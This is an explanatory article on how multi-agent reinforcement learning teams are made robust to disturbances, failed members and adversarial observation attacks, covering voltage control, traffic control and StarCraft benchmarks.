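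Li and colleagues also applied the tuned settings to ERNIE, a method that makes a team's policies less sensitive to disturbances during training. Compared with ERNIE on default settings, cooperation rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. Both versions used ERNIE, so the gains come from the settings and don't show that ERNIE is better than ordinary training. A comparison between a new defence and an old one can therefore mislead if only one has well-chosen settings.

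### Voltage control

The average gains weight each task equally, so the 12 tasks with hands and drones count for two-thirds of the average, and the voltage and traffic tasks count for one-sixth each. Their results suggest different settings.

In the voltage tasks, each inverter observes its own zone of the network and adjusts its reactive power. The inverters have to cooperate because the power at every bus affects the voltage at the others, and some buses have no inverter. The largest task has 38 inverters and 337 loads in 22 regions.

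Li and colleagues found that these inverters did better with separate neural networks than with one shared network. Sharing speeds up learning, since every controller's experience trains the same network, but inverters in different places need different policies. Sharing can also create a common weakness, because a false reading that misleads one inverter will probably mislead the others that use the same network.

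Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 or 0.95 also worked well in combination with other settings, which Li and colleagues attribute to the short episodes. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of its value, compared with 61% at the default of 0.99. Tuning the discount factor on the benchmark could therefore produce a policy that ignores slow consequences, like the loss of gas supply in Texas, because they take longer than a benchmark episode.

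### Traffic control

The three traffic tasks use a five-by-five grid of traffic lights and two columns of cars, one that has to catch up with its leader and one that has to slow down behind it. The original traffic environment includes a model of 28 intersections in Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because its controllers differ in what they observe and can do. The remaining street network is synthetic, so the results may not carry over to a city with irregular junctions.

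In the traffic tasks, sharing one network among all controllers helped in combination with other settings, because the controllers have similar observations and goals. The main text lists traffic among the environments where sharing does harm, but the appendix reports this benefit after examining how the settings interact. The final recommendation is to share a network among similar controllers and use separate ones for controllers with different roles. A higher discount factor also worked better in the traffic tasks, since episodes last about 1,000 steps and a queue can build up long after the decision that caused it.

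### Teams that lose a member for good

A team whose controllers act wrongly in 10% or 20% of steps can often correct the damage at the next step. If a controller is permanently lost, the team needs a different strategy, because another controller has to take over the lost one's work.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams with members missing. They trained teams against an attacker that tries to stop teammates from influencing one another. The attacker repeatedly divides the team into two groups and measures the mutual information between them, which is how much one group's actions reveal about what the other will see and do. For instance, if a teammate is equally likely to go left or right and a controller's next observation always shows which way it went, the mutual information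 is one bit. If the attacker hides that part of the observation, the mutual information drops to zero.

In one StarCraft example, the attacker isolated a unit from its seven teammates by hiding 35 parts of the unit's observation. The attacker chose these parts using only mutual information, and they matched the parts that showed the unit its teammates. The attacker also changes actions so that the groups stop coordinating. When some members were absent, teams trained against this attacker did substantially better than teams trained with earlier methods. This makes sense, because a controller that has practised without seeing its teammates depends on them less.

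Mguni and colleagues take a more direct approach: their Switcher makes members fail at critical moments during training. This improved final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft, 44.6% in the foraging game and 21.4% in a game of tag, though typical gains were smaller. The training also made failures rarer in tests with faults that differed from those in training.

Simulating more failures does not always help, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) studies drones that collect data and may drop out partway through a mission. Training teams of different sizes without any failures was enough to maintain performance after losses. If a team of five loses a drone, it becomes a team of four, which the policy has already been trained to handle. Adding more failures to the training did not consistently improve performance.

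This suggests an easy way to prepare for controllers that go offline, at least where the remaining ones can do the same work. It seems less promising for inverters, because losing the only inverter at the end of a long line is different from losing one of several near the substation. It also does not protect against a compromised controller that stays in service.

All these results come from simulations. Li and colleagues chose hand and drone simulators whose policies can run on real robots, but they report no physical trials. They also designed their software so that others can add tasks and learning methods, and it applies each disturbance separately from the policy. A grid company could use it to test the loss of a group of inverters. If ten of the 38 inverters in the largest voltage task came from one manufacturer, the test would set ε to 1 for those ten throughout the episode and leave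 the other 28 to control the voltage.
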